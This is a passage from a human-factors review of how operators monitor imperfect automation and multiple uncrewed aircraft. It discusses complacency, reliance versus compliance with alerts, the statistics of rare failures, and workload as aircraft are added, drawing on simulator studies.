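The researchers conclude that people monitoring several automated displays start from "system-wide trust", judging the system as a whole and trusting each part of it to a similar degree. If three displays that are 70%, 85% and 95% reliable handle the same number of cases, they produce 30, 15 and five failures per 100 cases, respectively. The least reliable display then accounts for 60% of the failures but gets about a third of the operator's visual attention. The operator may therefore check that display too little and the most reliable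 one too much.

These results are compatible with those of Gegoff and colleagues. Gegoff's participants each had one aid with one level of reliability and received feedback after every mission, whereas Foroughi's had to work out which of three displays was the worst while monitoring all of them. People may respond to a system's overall reliability without noticing that some parts are less reliable than others. If so, someone supervising several aircraft would give the one with a poor record no more attention than the others.

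Experience might help operators detect automation failures. PsyPost reports on a study of fighter pilots and drone swarms that looked for a "pull-down effect", in which low trust in one part of a system lowers trust in the rest. Experienced pilots could tell reliable uncrewed aircraft from unreliable ones, so one unreliable aircraft did not necessarily lower their trust in the others. But the study examined trust, and a person who knows which aircraft is unreliable may still not look at it often enough to catch its faults.

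### A single failure in a long run of correct output

Even a 5% failure rate is far higher than operators would tolerate in flight. Sibley and colleagues came closer to real conditions by having 73 participants monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes with only two automation failures, one miss and one false alarm.

Only 34% of participants correctly identified the automation's miss, while 67% identified its false alarm. Given the sample size, the true detection rate for that particular miss could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 46%, so most people would not have noticed it. The result does not show how many would have spotted the same thing unaided, so a difficult visual search could also explain the low detection rate.

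After the failures, trust fell among participants who noticed them and rose among those who did not. To someone who misses a failure, the automation appears to have kept working perfectly, so the rise in trust fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

The eye-tracking data suggest that where and how participants looked affected detection. Participants who caught the failures looked at the central feed more often and for longer at a time. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it.

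People's expectations may affect how well they detect automation failures, even when their experience is the same. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested this with simulated air traffic control. The automation was supposed to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft, and it failed once. The researchers used instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be and whether they expected its reliability to change over time. Participants detected the failure better when it came at a time when they expected reliability to be low.

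This is useful evidence for the prediction because the automation did not get worse. It is also useful to designers. If an operator can learn beforehand that the automation is weaker in certain conditions, such as over cluttered terrain, a well-timed warning may improve detection without any practice failures. Such a warning is more specific than a general reminder that automation can fail.

Bowden and colleagues also found that automation reduced participants' workload but did not improve their performance on the tasks they still did by hand. Participants also reported feeling more disengaged. This fits less well with the idea that people move their attention from the automated task to their other work. Some of the attention that automation freed seems not to have been put to use, which makes it harder to defend reduced checking as a sensible trade-off.

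A newer air traffic control experiment from the University of Western Australia kept reliability fixed and studied changes in the operator. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in three 30-minute scenarios. The automation failed on six of 30 conflicts. It resolved conflicts itself for half the participants. For the rest, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant had to decide whether the aircraft would come too close.

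Every three minutes the simulation paused, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. They resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. They resolved more when their trust was above their own average, although a simple theory of complacency would predict the opposite. An earlier experiment by the same team had also found that rising trust slowed people's responses. Griffiths and colleagues say these inconsistencies need more research. Until someone explains them, a rise in an operator's trust rating is a poor predictor of missed conflicts.

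### The arithmetic of rare failures

When each operator encounters only one automation failure, a study needs many operators to show that the miss rate is low. Suppose six operators each encounter one automation error and all six catch it. The observed miss rate is zero, but if each operator had a 39% chance of missing the error, all six would still catch it about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is therefore about 39%.

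In general, the upper bound after *n* operators have each caught their one error is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Operators who each met one error and caught it | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Giving the same six operators ten errors each would produce 60 observations, but these would be less informative than one observation from each of 60 people. An operator who misses one error is probably more likely than others to miss the next. Noticing an error also changes the operator, as the fall in trust in Sibley and colleagues' experiment indicates, so only the first failure tests someone who has not yet seen one. Researchers therefore use single failures even though this requires many sessions. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), for example, tested whether people monitoring simulated aircraft displays would detect a single failure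 over three sessions. With that design, observing 59 first failures would require 59 participants and 177 sessions.

Real faults can be much rarer than those in laboratory studies. If each aircraft has one fault per 10,000 flight hours, a supervisor of 20 aircraft meets one fault every 500 hours on watch on average, or about one in every 62 eight-hour shifts. A laboratory that reproduced this rate in 40-minute sessions would need an average of 750 sessions to see a single fault.

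Experimenters have to make failures more common. Two failures in 40 minutes is three an hour, or 1,500 times the rate in this example. The "high-reliability" condition of the 1992 experiment, with two failures every ten minutes, had 6,000 times the rate. These ratios are only a rough guide, because misread sensor feeds and drifting meters are different from aircraft faults. They suggest that participants in most experiments get far more reminders that automation can fail than a working supervisor would. If expecting failures improves detection, as Bowden and colleagues found, laboratory detection rates may in this respect overstate how well working supervisors detect failures.

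Supervisors also cannot easily learn the fault rate from their own experience. Someone who has watched 20 aircraft for 1,500 hours without a fault has seen 30,000 fault-free flight hours. At a rate of one fault per 10,000 flight hours, supervisors would see an average of three faults in that time, but about 5% would see none. Nearly 190 fault-free eight-hour shifts are only just enough evidence to rule out that rate.

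*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and trust the system too much. A supervisor of 20 such systems would expect one failure in 500,000 hours on watch. Almost all supervisors would retire without seeing one, so they would have to learn about the risk from training or from other people's records.

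### Adding aircraft

A supervisor encounters more faults when supervising more aircraft. If each aircraft has one fault per 10,000 flight hours, someone who spends 1,000 hours a year on watch would encounter a fault once in ten years with one aircraft, and twice a year with 20. The more frequent faults might make the supervisor a little more watchful, but they are still rare, and the supervisor must divide their attention between 20 aircraft.

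A simple model separates the effect of dividing attention from the effect of complacency. The supervisor's other duties leave time to check one aircraft's health every three seconds, and the supervisor checks each aircraft in turn. A fault warning appears at a random moment and stays on the screen for 15 seconds. The supervisor notices it if they check that aircraft during that time. In the last column of the table, a complacent supervisor checks half as often.

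| Aircraft | Time between looks at the same aircraft | Faults in 10,000 hours on watch | Faults missed when looking as often as possible | Faults missed when looking half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 seconds | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 60 seconds | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |

When a supervisor looks as often as possible, going from ten aircraft to 20 doubles the number of faults but triples the number missed. Complacency adds 2.5 missed faults whatever the number of aircraft. That is all of the misses with five aircraft but only one in seven with 20, where the rest happen because nobody could look at every aircraft often enough.

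Real supervisors do not look at aircraft in strict rotation. Extra aircraft also bring extra pictures and messages, which would leave less time for health checks than the model allows. Consistent with this, Foroughi and colleagues found that people detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high. In the model, a supervisor of 20 aircraft could take up to a minute to notice a fault, or up to two minutes if they looked half as often, even if each warning stayed on the screen until they acknowledged it.

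## False alarms and missed alerts

A supervisor who has to look at each aircraft in turn will miss some warnings even without being complacent. An audible alert can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, so designers often add one for faults in an aircraft's systems. But the alert can fail to sound during a real fault (a miss) or sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). A single reliability figure combines these two errors, although they may change the supervisor's behaviour in different ways.

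### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished relying on a warning system's silence from complying with its alerts. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People who stay in the building while it is silent are relying on it, and people who leave when it goes off are complying with it.

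The distinction leads to two predictions. If an aid misses faults, its silence is less reliable evidence that nothing is wrong, so operators should check the gauges themselves while it is silent. That takes attention from their other tasks, but they can still respond at once to an alert. Operators whose aid gives false alarms should respond slowly to alerts or ignore some of them, because an alert is less likely to indicate a real fault. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. These operators can still leave the gauges alone while the aid is silent.

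Complacency about an alerting aid is excessive reliance, in which the operator checks the gauges less often than they should given how often the aid misses faults. Ignoring a true alert is a lack of compliance and usually comes from too little trust. Either can lead to a missed fault, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the failure-detection rate alone. They also need different remedies, because a reminder to double-check the automation might reduce complacency but make responses to alerts even slower.

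How much an operator should rely on an aid's silence and comply with its alerts depends partly on how common faults are. Suppose a health monitor takes 1,000 readings, one of which shows a fault. The monitor catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. On average it will sound about 11 times, and about ten of those alerts will be false. But when it stays silent, it misses a fault only about once in 99,000 readings. It is therefore sensible for an operator to rely heavily on the monitor's silence, and perhaps also to finish another job before looking into an alert.

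Lowering the threshold at which an aid sounds an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. Designers usually set it low because they expect a missed fault to do more harm than a false alarm. In some air traffic control systems, more than half the alerts may be false. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice in systems that look for underwater mines. A low threshold protects against misses only if operators keep responding to the alerts.

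### Student pilots with an imperfect alert

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested both predictions and tracked participants' eye movements. Thirty-nine student pilots each controlled one simulated uncrewed aircraft through a practice leg and nine experimental legs. Their main task was to fly to a target, circle it, and report what the camera showed, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched the camera picture for small, camouflaged targets.

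They also watched gauges for system failures. There were ten, each lasting 30 seconds. If the pilot missed one, the screen then flashed red and an alarm sounded. Some failures came while the pilot was following the route (low workload), and others while inspecting a target (high workload). Ten failures in nine legs is a lot, but experts on the US Army's Hunter and Shadow aircraft had led the researchers to think frequent failures were plausible.

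One group of pilots had no alerts, and another had an aid that sounded for every failure and never gave a false alarm. The other two groups had aids that the researchers described as 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told pilots whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error would be more common.

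| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
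| Looking time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time on the camera picture, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The time to the first look runs from the start of the failure for the unaided group and from the alert for the others. The shares of looking time, including those for the map and the message box, total between 104% and 111% in each group, so they are better for comparing groups than as exact amounts.

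At low workload, pilots with even the imperfect aids detected every failure, and did so faster than pilots without an aid. Under high workload, pilots with either imperfect aid did far worse than pilots with none. Performance on the main task dropped little in any group, so pilots seem to have prioritized it over monitoring the gauges and searching for camouflaged targets.

The eye movements mostly fit Meyer's distinction. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took with no sound to prompt them. While nothing was happening, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent the most time looking at the gauges, even more than unaided pilots. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, although the differences between groups on that task were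 not statistically significant.

The false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure, so its users could have left the gauges alone most of the time. Yet they looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did, and twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots suspicious of the system in general.

False alarms also appear to have slowed pilots after they looked. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid responded about 18.5 seconds later than those with the perfect aid, but their first look came only 11.5 seconds later. Wickens and colleagues attributed the remaining roughly seven seconds to pilots checking that the alert was true. That estimate is rough, because in the unaided group the average first look came later than the average response, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same failures.

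The pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid missed some failures even though an alert had sounded, so distrust is a better explanation than complacency. The result for the miss-prone aid is harder to interpret. These pilots watched the gauges closely when they had little else to do, which is the opposite of complacency. But the looking-time data cover only low workload, and all the missed failures occurred under high workload. Once a target inspection began, pilots may have stopped checking the gauges and relied on an aid they knew was unreliable. Unaided pilots detected 92% of failures under the same load, so there was usually time to look.

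These percentages are based on few events. Judging from the statistical tests, the detection results cover about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight in each group, and each pilot had only ten failures across both workloads. If half of these came under high workload, each group would have had about 40 such failures, and the gap between 42% and 58% would be six or seven detected failures. The published *p* value for that gap is 0.04, but with so few pilots this is consistent only with a test for a difference in one direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a value above 0.05. The drop from 92% without an aid is much larger and therefore more convincing.

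The false-alarm-prone aid gave only three false alarms in the whole experiment, so some failures probably occurred before a pilot had heard all three. The advance warning about false alarms may have slowed pilots' responses as much as the false alarms did.

### A tracking task with 32 errors

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two related experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants again flew a simulated aircraft, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. With an unreliable aid, they handled system failures worse when it gave false alarms and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

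The same two researchers soon became less sure. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) reinterpret those data as a sign that false alarms affected both responses, although the measures had been too insensitive to establish this. For their new experiment, they used a task without aircraft that let them measure performance on the second job continuously.

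Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they monitored one gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then work out whether the total was within a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which changed with every trial. Each participant completed 20 practice trials and 80 experimental trials of 30 seconds, and the reading left the safe range in half of them. After each trial, the screen flashed green for a correct response or red for an incorrect one.

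Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%) and made only one kind of error. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. The miss-prone aid sounded in only eight of the 40 trials with a failure and never gave a false alarm. Participants again knew which kind of error to expect.

When the miss-prone aid failed to signal a failure, participants also missed it in only 5% of cases. When the other aid gave a false alarm, participants accepted it in 35%. The first two rows of the table below combine these rates with those for trials in which the aid was right. For example, participants with the miss-prone aid reported all eight failures that had an alert and 95% of the 32 that did not, or 38.4 out of 40.

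| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that participants reported | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Normal trials that participants reported as failures | 7% | 30% | 18% |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Participants with the miss-prone aid caught as many failures as those with the perfect aid, although they had an alert for only one failure in five. Participants missed few failures through distrust of the false-alarm-prone aid. They reported 93%, and following the aid blindly would have meant reporting every failure. The aid's main effects were slower responses and many false reports. Participants who knew that their aid was perfect also overruled it, on 4% of its alerts and 7% of its silences.

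Tracking error on the joystick task showed how much attention participants gave the gauge before any failure or alert. In the first seconds of each trial, it averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

The high error with the false-alarm-prone aid counts against the independence of reliance and compliance. Because that aid never missed a problem, participants could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but they evidently kept checking it. Misses did not reduce compliance, since participants with the miss-prone aid responded to alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid.

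Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may be distracting. False alarms may also reduce overall trust in the aid more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may discover a miss only at the end of a trial or not at all. Or participants may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly. The last explanation is plausible because this aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, and nearly half of those alerts were false. Someone who expects to check the gauge nine times out of ten has good reason to start early, whether or not they trust the aid's silence. But participants then took longer to decide, which Dixon and colleagues consider a problem for this explanation.

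### Why 32 errors differ from one

The 5% figure seems to contradict Sibley and colleagues' finding that only 34% of participants identified an automated search aid's single miss, but the two experiments put participants in very different situations.

The miss-prone aid missed a failure in 32 of the 72 trials in which it gave no alert, or 44%. In the earlier example, checking became worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeded 10%. At 44%, even a fairly demanding check would be worthwhile, so participants who checked nearly every time were behaving much as an ideal observer would. Sibley's participants had far less reason to check, because they encountered only one miss in 40 minutes.

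The students in the tracking experiment also knew which kind of error was coming, and feedback after every trial corrected anyone who had begun to rely on the aid. They had plenty of practice at recognising failures, whereas someone who encounters a single error has to recognise an unfamiliar event, often without knowing to expect one.

The 5% figure is an average over 32 errors, so it also gives almost no information about how people respond to a first, unexpected miss. Five per cent of 32 is 1.6, so the result would be the same if participants typically missed the first one or two errors and caught the rest. Practice probably gave them some experience of the aid's misses before the count began, which makes this pattern less likely.

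Advance warning helped the student pilots in the simulated aircraft much less. They also knew that their aid would miss failures, but they detected only 58% of them under high workload. They had fewer errors to learn from and a more demanding set of tasks.

### Whether reliance and compliance are independent

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that the rate of false alarms affected only compliance and the rate of misses affected only reliance, as would be expected if the two responses were fully independent. Eighty-eight participants did a flight task while a signalling system, 90% or 60% reliable, helped with a second task. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others.

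In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), participants monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid's errors changed both participants' reliance on the perfect aids and their compliance with them, and false alarms had a larger effect on both than misses did. If one health monitor keeps giving false alarms, a supervisor of several aircraft could therefore respond more slowly to all the other monitors. Similarly, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) reports that an unreliable drone reduced people's trust in a second, perfectly reliable drone and their use of it.

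Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, examined the idea that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. Their experiment made false alarms and missed alerts equally noticeable. Sixty-eight participants used a collision-avoidance aid while monitoring simulated drones. According to Yamani's account, the experiment compared a perfect aid with aids that were 70% reliable. Compliance meant agreeing with the aid when it gave a warning, and reliance meant agreeing when it gave none.

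Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. This symmetry suggests that some of the extra harm from false alarms in earlier experiments came from how obvious they were.

Comparing the two aids does not show that compliance and reliance are independent, however. Suppose false alarms reduced compliance by 30 percentage points and reliance by ten, while misses reduced compliance by ten and reliance by 30. The results would show the same pattern, even though each kind of error had affected both responses. Determining whether false alarms affect reliance requires a comparison with an aid that makes no errors or with people who have no aid.

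Measuring compliance by how often participants agree with alerts can also hide a cry-wolf effect. In the tracking experiment, participants agreed with 93% of the false-alarm-prone aid's true alerts but took four times as long to respond as participants with the perfect aid. A delay of just over a second hardly matters in that task, but a delay of 18 seconds, as in the simulated aircraft, could matter a great deal.

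*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), discussing Meyer's work, calls compliance and reliance "somewhat independent". This description fits the evidence better than full independence or a single kind of trust. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, also rejected a single process after an experiment in which people used a diagnostic aid to search images for enemy targets. Misses had little effect on compliance in the Illinois experiments, whereas false alarms reduced reliance in some studies and not in others.

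Trust ratings may be a better guide to compliance than to reliance. Chancey and Handley found that trust accounted for the effect of false alarms on compliance, but their evidence suggested that it did not account for the effect of misses on reliance. Yamani reports the same difference in the drone experiment. People may watch the gauges because they know the aid misses faults, regardless of how they feel about it. If so, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to identify people who are complacent when the aid is silent.

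### Distrust compared with complacency

At about 60% reliability, the Illinois experiments give more evidence of distrust than of complacency. In the simulated aircraft, the larger loss of detections came with the aid prone to false alarms, as pilots ignored true alerts or responded late. But that experiment was small, so the size of the loss is uncertain, and the tracking task produced hardly any loss of detections at the same nominal reliability. Dixon and colleagues cite related work in which false alarms also disrupted people's other tasks, including an experiment by Levinthal and Wickens with several aircraft.

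A lower alert threshold can still be the better choice. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task and a cockpit display that warned of other aircraft on course to come too close. The first 12 pilots used an aid that made ten misses and ten false alarms among 80 aircraft. Another 12 used one that made four misses and 16 false alarms. The second group was much better at distinguishing real conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 against 1.89 on a scale where zero is guessing. It also made smaller tracking errors and responded no more slowly overall.

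Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. Some pilots with the second aid may have turned to the traffic display later, when conflicts were easier to recognise. About 70% of that aid's alerts were true, compared with 56% in the tracking experiment, so pilots had less reason to doubt them. Wickens and Colcombe advise against assuming that the benefit would remain if most alerts were false.

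People often underuse good alarm systems, as they do other good aids. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give two possible reasons: people are overconfident in their own judgement, and they trust the alarm too little.

Participants in these experiments knew about the aids' errors and met them often, so they had little opportunity to become complacent. Yamani describes error rates of around 30% as unrealistically high, and the Illinois aids made even more errors. The results therefore don't show that distrust is the greater danger with a highly reliable aid. With the health monitor in the earlier example, an operator would hear roughly ten false alarms for every true alert and would almost never encounter a fault that the monitor missed. That operator could become slow to respond to alerts and also stop looking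 at the gauges. Distrust and complacency would then each cause some of the missed faults.

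## The number of aircraft per operator

An operator with more aircraft has more alerts to answer, more gauges to watch and more routes to approve. The operator will miss some failures because of overload, since one person can attend to only so much in a minute. They may miss others because of complacency, if they cope by skipping checks they still had time to make.

Aerospace America describes a paper in which researchers reported consistent feedback that operators supervising several vehicles would not be able to monitor them all at once. Operators would have to leave more routine work to automation and keep their attention for emergencies. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the researchers present the paper, said they considered more than four aircraft problematic.

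### Telling overload from complacency

Experimenters cannot tell the two explanations apart just by giving people two aircraft and then eight and counting the errors they miss. They also need participants who do the same task without an aid at each number of aircraft. The table below gives three invented sets of results for a task in which participants must reject bad routes, some with an aid that recommends routes and the rest without one.

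| Bad routes rejected | Two aircraft, no aid | Eight aircraft, no aid | Two aircraft, with aid | Eight aircraft, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload alone | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| Complacency alone | 90% | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 85% | 45% |

Among people with the aid, overload alone and complacency alone would produce the same drop, from 85% to 55%. Testing people without the aid distinguishes the two causes. If they also lose 30 percentage points, eight aircraft are too many for the time available. If they still reject 90% of the bad routes, the task left enough time to find them, and people with the aid failed to use that time.

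Even then, the aided participants may have behaved sensibly, because each check can delay more work when there are more aircraft. Suppose an operator loses 0.5 points on average by accepting a recommendation unchecked, and a check takes ten seconds. With two aircraft, those ten seconds may delay nothing important and lose the operator 0.1 points, so checking is worthwhile. With eight, they may hold up two other aircraft and lose the operator a full point, so the ideal operator would stop checking. A drop in checking as aircraft are added therefore counts as complacency only if it exceeds the ideal operator's. Skipping checks during idle moments would be much stronger evidence, and an experimenter can look for it by logging what participants do between tasks.

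Adding aircraft usually adds work. An experimenter could keep the number of decisions constant by sending the operator, say, 40 recommendations an hour from either two aircraft or eight. Any change in performance would then come from keeping track of more aircraft.

### One, two and four aircraft with an imperfect aid

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) came close to this design. Their 12 participants supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft, either with no decision aid or with one that used management by consent or management by exception. The aid was right either 100% or 95% of the time. According to McCarley and Wickens's *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, the aircraft flew preprogrammed paths, and participants had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one at unknown locations while avoiding enemy fire. They also had to deal with events as they came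 up, with help from the aid.

Participants were more likely to detect the 95% reliable aid's false alarms under management by consent than under management by exception. This result compares two ways of using the aid and does not show that people caught fewer errors as the number of aircraft rose. An aid that is right 95% of the time also gives participants few errors to catch. If each participant received 20 recommendations in a mission, one would be wrong on average, and 12 participants would face about 12 errors in total.

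The effects of adding aircraft look more like overload than complacency. Participants without an aid managed events worse as the number of aircraft rose. Chen and colleagues report that situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, fell with more aircraft in all three conditions, and most steeply among people with no aid. These people had no advice to accept too readily, so complacency about advice cannot explain their decline.

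With the 95% reliable aid, participants reported a higher workload under management by consent than under management by exception because they took extra time to verify that the aid was right. This checking may have been excessive, or the risk of losing an aircraft may have justified it. Even with the extra checking, management by consent gave the best ratio of enemy targets destroyed to missiles fired.

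McCarley and Wickens say that trust decreased as the number of aircraft increased. Chen and colleagues report in more detail that trust rose with the number of aircraft under management by consent when the aid was perfect, but fell under both management by consent and management by exception when the aid was 95% reliable. If so, extra aircraft did not make people more trusting of an aid that made mistakes. Supervising four aircraft may have given them more opportunities to see it go wrong.

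Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) also compared two and four aircraft. Participants responded to unidentified aircraft, re-planned routes, looked for targets in images and watched a status indicator. The automation proposed solutions for the images and the routes. It was right 75% or 98% of the time on images and 75% or 100% on routes. Under management by exception, it carried out its proposal after 40 seconds for an image and 15 seconds for a route unless the participant stepped in.

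With four aircraft, participants took longer over images, routes and the status indicator, and their aircraft spent more time in threat zones. They were also less likely to act before the automation did. This is some of the most direct evidence that people leave more to the automation when they have more aircraft, but a queue of tasks could produce the same result even if they trusted the automation no more than before. Suppose three images arrive together, each takes 20 seconds to examine, and the automation deals with any that remain after 40 seconds. The participant has time to examine only two, so the automation deals with the third.

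To tell whether the participants were complacent, a researcher would need to know if they were still busy with another image when the automation acted, had already judged the proposal correct, or had time to look and did not. Chen and colleagues add that participants in this study used the automation little in any condition, which suggests that relying on it heavily was not their main problem.

### From three aircraft to five

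In an earlier study from the same Air Force laboratory, Draper, Calhoun and Ruff (2003) compared two and four aircraft in MIIIRO. The number of aircraft made no significant difference except in combination with other variables, according to *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004). Nelson and colleagues therefore tested three and five aircraft.

The participants were 24 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who had to perform every task perfectly in practice before they could start. Each then completed one eight-minute trial with three aircraft and one with five, in varying order. The researchers told the cadets which tasks had priority. Identifying unknown aircraft came first, followed by judging new routes, picking out enemy tanks in images, responding to a status light within ten seconds, and counting symbols on the map to recall later.

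| | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Status-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Time to accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to respond to an unidentified aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Rated situation awareness | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Rated workload | 4.2 | 7.0 |

All the differences except the one for enemy tanks were statistically significant. The cadets stayed as accurate on the images, but they took longer over the two most important tasks and failed at many more of the status-light tasks. This is roughly what one would expect of people who have too much to do and drop a low-priority task with a short deadline first. They also rated their own performance lower with five aircraft, so they knew they were struggling.

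The route task comes closest to a test of complacency. The computer suggested a new route, and the cadet had to accept it unless it passed through a threat area or crossed another aircraft's route. Going from three aircraft to five doubled the number of other routes to compare it with, from two to four, but the time for each decision rose by only about a quarter. The cadets may have made each comparison less carefully, or they may have been able to see all the crossings at a glance. The share of bad routes they accepted would help to decide between these explanations, but Nelson and colleagues did not include it in the four performance measures they analysed.

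The trials also included no emergencies, such as a fire on board. Nelson and colleagues suspected that an emergency would worsen performance and workload so much that two or three aircraft might be the most one supervisor should have.

### Going from one aircraft to two

Adding a single aircraft can worsen performance when the operator has to do more of the flying. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, tested 24 pilots on the usual Illinois tasks (reporting on targets, searching the ground and watching for system failures) with one simulated aircraft and with two. In one condition the pilots had only visual displays, in another they heard some of the information, and in a third the automation kept the aircraft on its path.

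Performance on all three tasks was worse with two aircraft. Auditory alerts for system failures and an automated flight path both improved performance and reduced the drop caused by the second aircraft. The alerts were particularly useful because pilots could listen while they looked at something else. The benefit of automating the flight path suggests that the pilots had been short of time and attention. If the second aircraft had harmed performance mainly by making them complacent, this automation would probably have made performance worse by giving them one more thing to be complacent about.

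Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) made the same comparison between one and two aircraft, using 36 licensed pilots. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that in this study sound alerts helped only with the tasks they were about, whereas automation also helped with other tasks. Dixon and colleagues thought that one person might fully control two aircraft if the automation was reliable. They were more doubtful if the automation was unreliable, because the operator would then have to find time to make up for its errors on both aircraft.

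### Losing track of where the aircraft are

Nelson's cadets rated their own situation awareness, but people may not know what they have failed to notice. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tried a more objective measure. Five military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, sat in a helicopter simulator and assigned tasks to uncrewed aircraft on a touchscreen map. They began with one aircraft and worked up to seven. Occasionally, the pilots received a message to look at a particular aircraft. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the researchers measured how long their gaze took to reach it.

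| Uncrewed aircraft | Responses measured | Median time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots' awareness seemed to fall once they had more than two aircraft, though the evidence is weak. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the median for four aircraft was close to the median for two. The researchers attribute a few slow responses with two aircraft to too little training, and say that the change from two to three would have been significant without them. But the pilots always supervised the smaller numbers of aircraft first, so practice and tiredness changed along with the number of aircraft.

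The pilots' eye movements are more informative than the averages. Pilots looked almost straight at an aircraft when they knew where it was. When they were less sure, they often looked first at another object, and were more likely to look at one they had recently dealt with. A supervisor who tends to remember the aircraft that last needed attention could lose track of one that hasn't needed any for a while. This could happen to a conscientious operator as well as a complacent one. Looking in the wrong place for half a second would do little harm by itself, but losing track of an aircraft could matter more if nothing prompted the operator to look for it.

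### Whether busy operators accept more advice

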